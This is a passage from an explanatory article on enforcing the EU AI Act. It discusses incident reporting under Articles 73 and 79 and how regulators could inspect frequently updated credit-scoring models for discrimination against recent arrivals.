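But financial rules mainly protect banks and their depositors from losses. If a model underestimates the risk of default, the bank loses money and attracts its supervisor's attention. Overestimating the risk for recent arrivals loses the bank some profit but doesn't threaten its solvency. A lender that relied on its existing checks would probably find the first error and miss the second. To provide equivalent protection, it would also have to monitor approval rates by group, collect some evidence about refused applicants, and check human oversight.

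Article 73(9) similarly simplifies incident reporting. If a provider of an Annex III system has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, it needs to report under the AI Act only infringements of fundamental rights. The draft guidance gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of such an infringement in the financial sector, so the lender would still have to report its error with recent arrivals.

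The shortcut makes more difference for a water company. If the company built its own control system and a fault contaminated the supply, it would report this under the EU's rules on critical infrastructure rather than the AI Act. The authority that specialises in AI might then hear of the fault late or not at all. The article refers to the provider's own reporting duties, so if an outside vendor without such duties had supplied the system, it would still have to report the fault under the AI Act.

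### Inspecting a model that has since changed

An authority that suspects a breach can obtain detailed documentation and even copies of the system's code, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025). It can order corrections or the system's removal from the market, and it can impose fines. Article 74 also gives it access to the training data, but it can demand source code only if other methods of checking have proved insufficient.

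The model may change faster than the authority can act. After a serious-incident report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and the lender would normally release a new version in that time. When an authority orders a correction under Article 79, it can allow up to 15 working days, enough time for three more weekly versions. An inspector who tested only the current version could miss that a lender's January model had broken the law.

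With the saved versions and the logs, the authority could do better by scoring the applications of 1,000 refused recent arrivals with each of the just over 100 versions since January 2028. This would take a computer minutes. If every version refused nearly all of them, the fault would lie in the lender's training procedure, and a new set of parameters would not fix it. If the refusals began with version 60, the inspector would know to examine the update that produced that version.

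An order should then target the update procedure and its limits. An order to stop using version 106 would have no effect if the lender was about to install version 107. A useful order would require the lender to add a test for recent arrivals to its change plan and block any version that failed it. For an online learner, the authority may also have to order the provider to pause updates while the authority investigates.

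It is less clear who would do this work. The market surveillance authority for a bank's credit model is normally the financial supervisor, which knows credit risk well but may have little experience of discrimination law. When it receives a report of this kind, it must inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights. Lewis and colleagues count nine such bodies in Ireland, as well as ten agencies and departments that oversee the products in Annex I. Their open questions include what part market surveillance authorities will play in deciding whether a system has breached fundamental rights.
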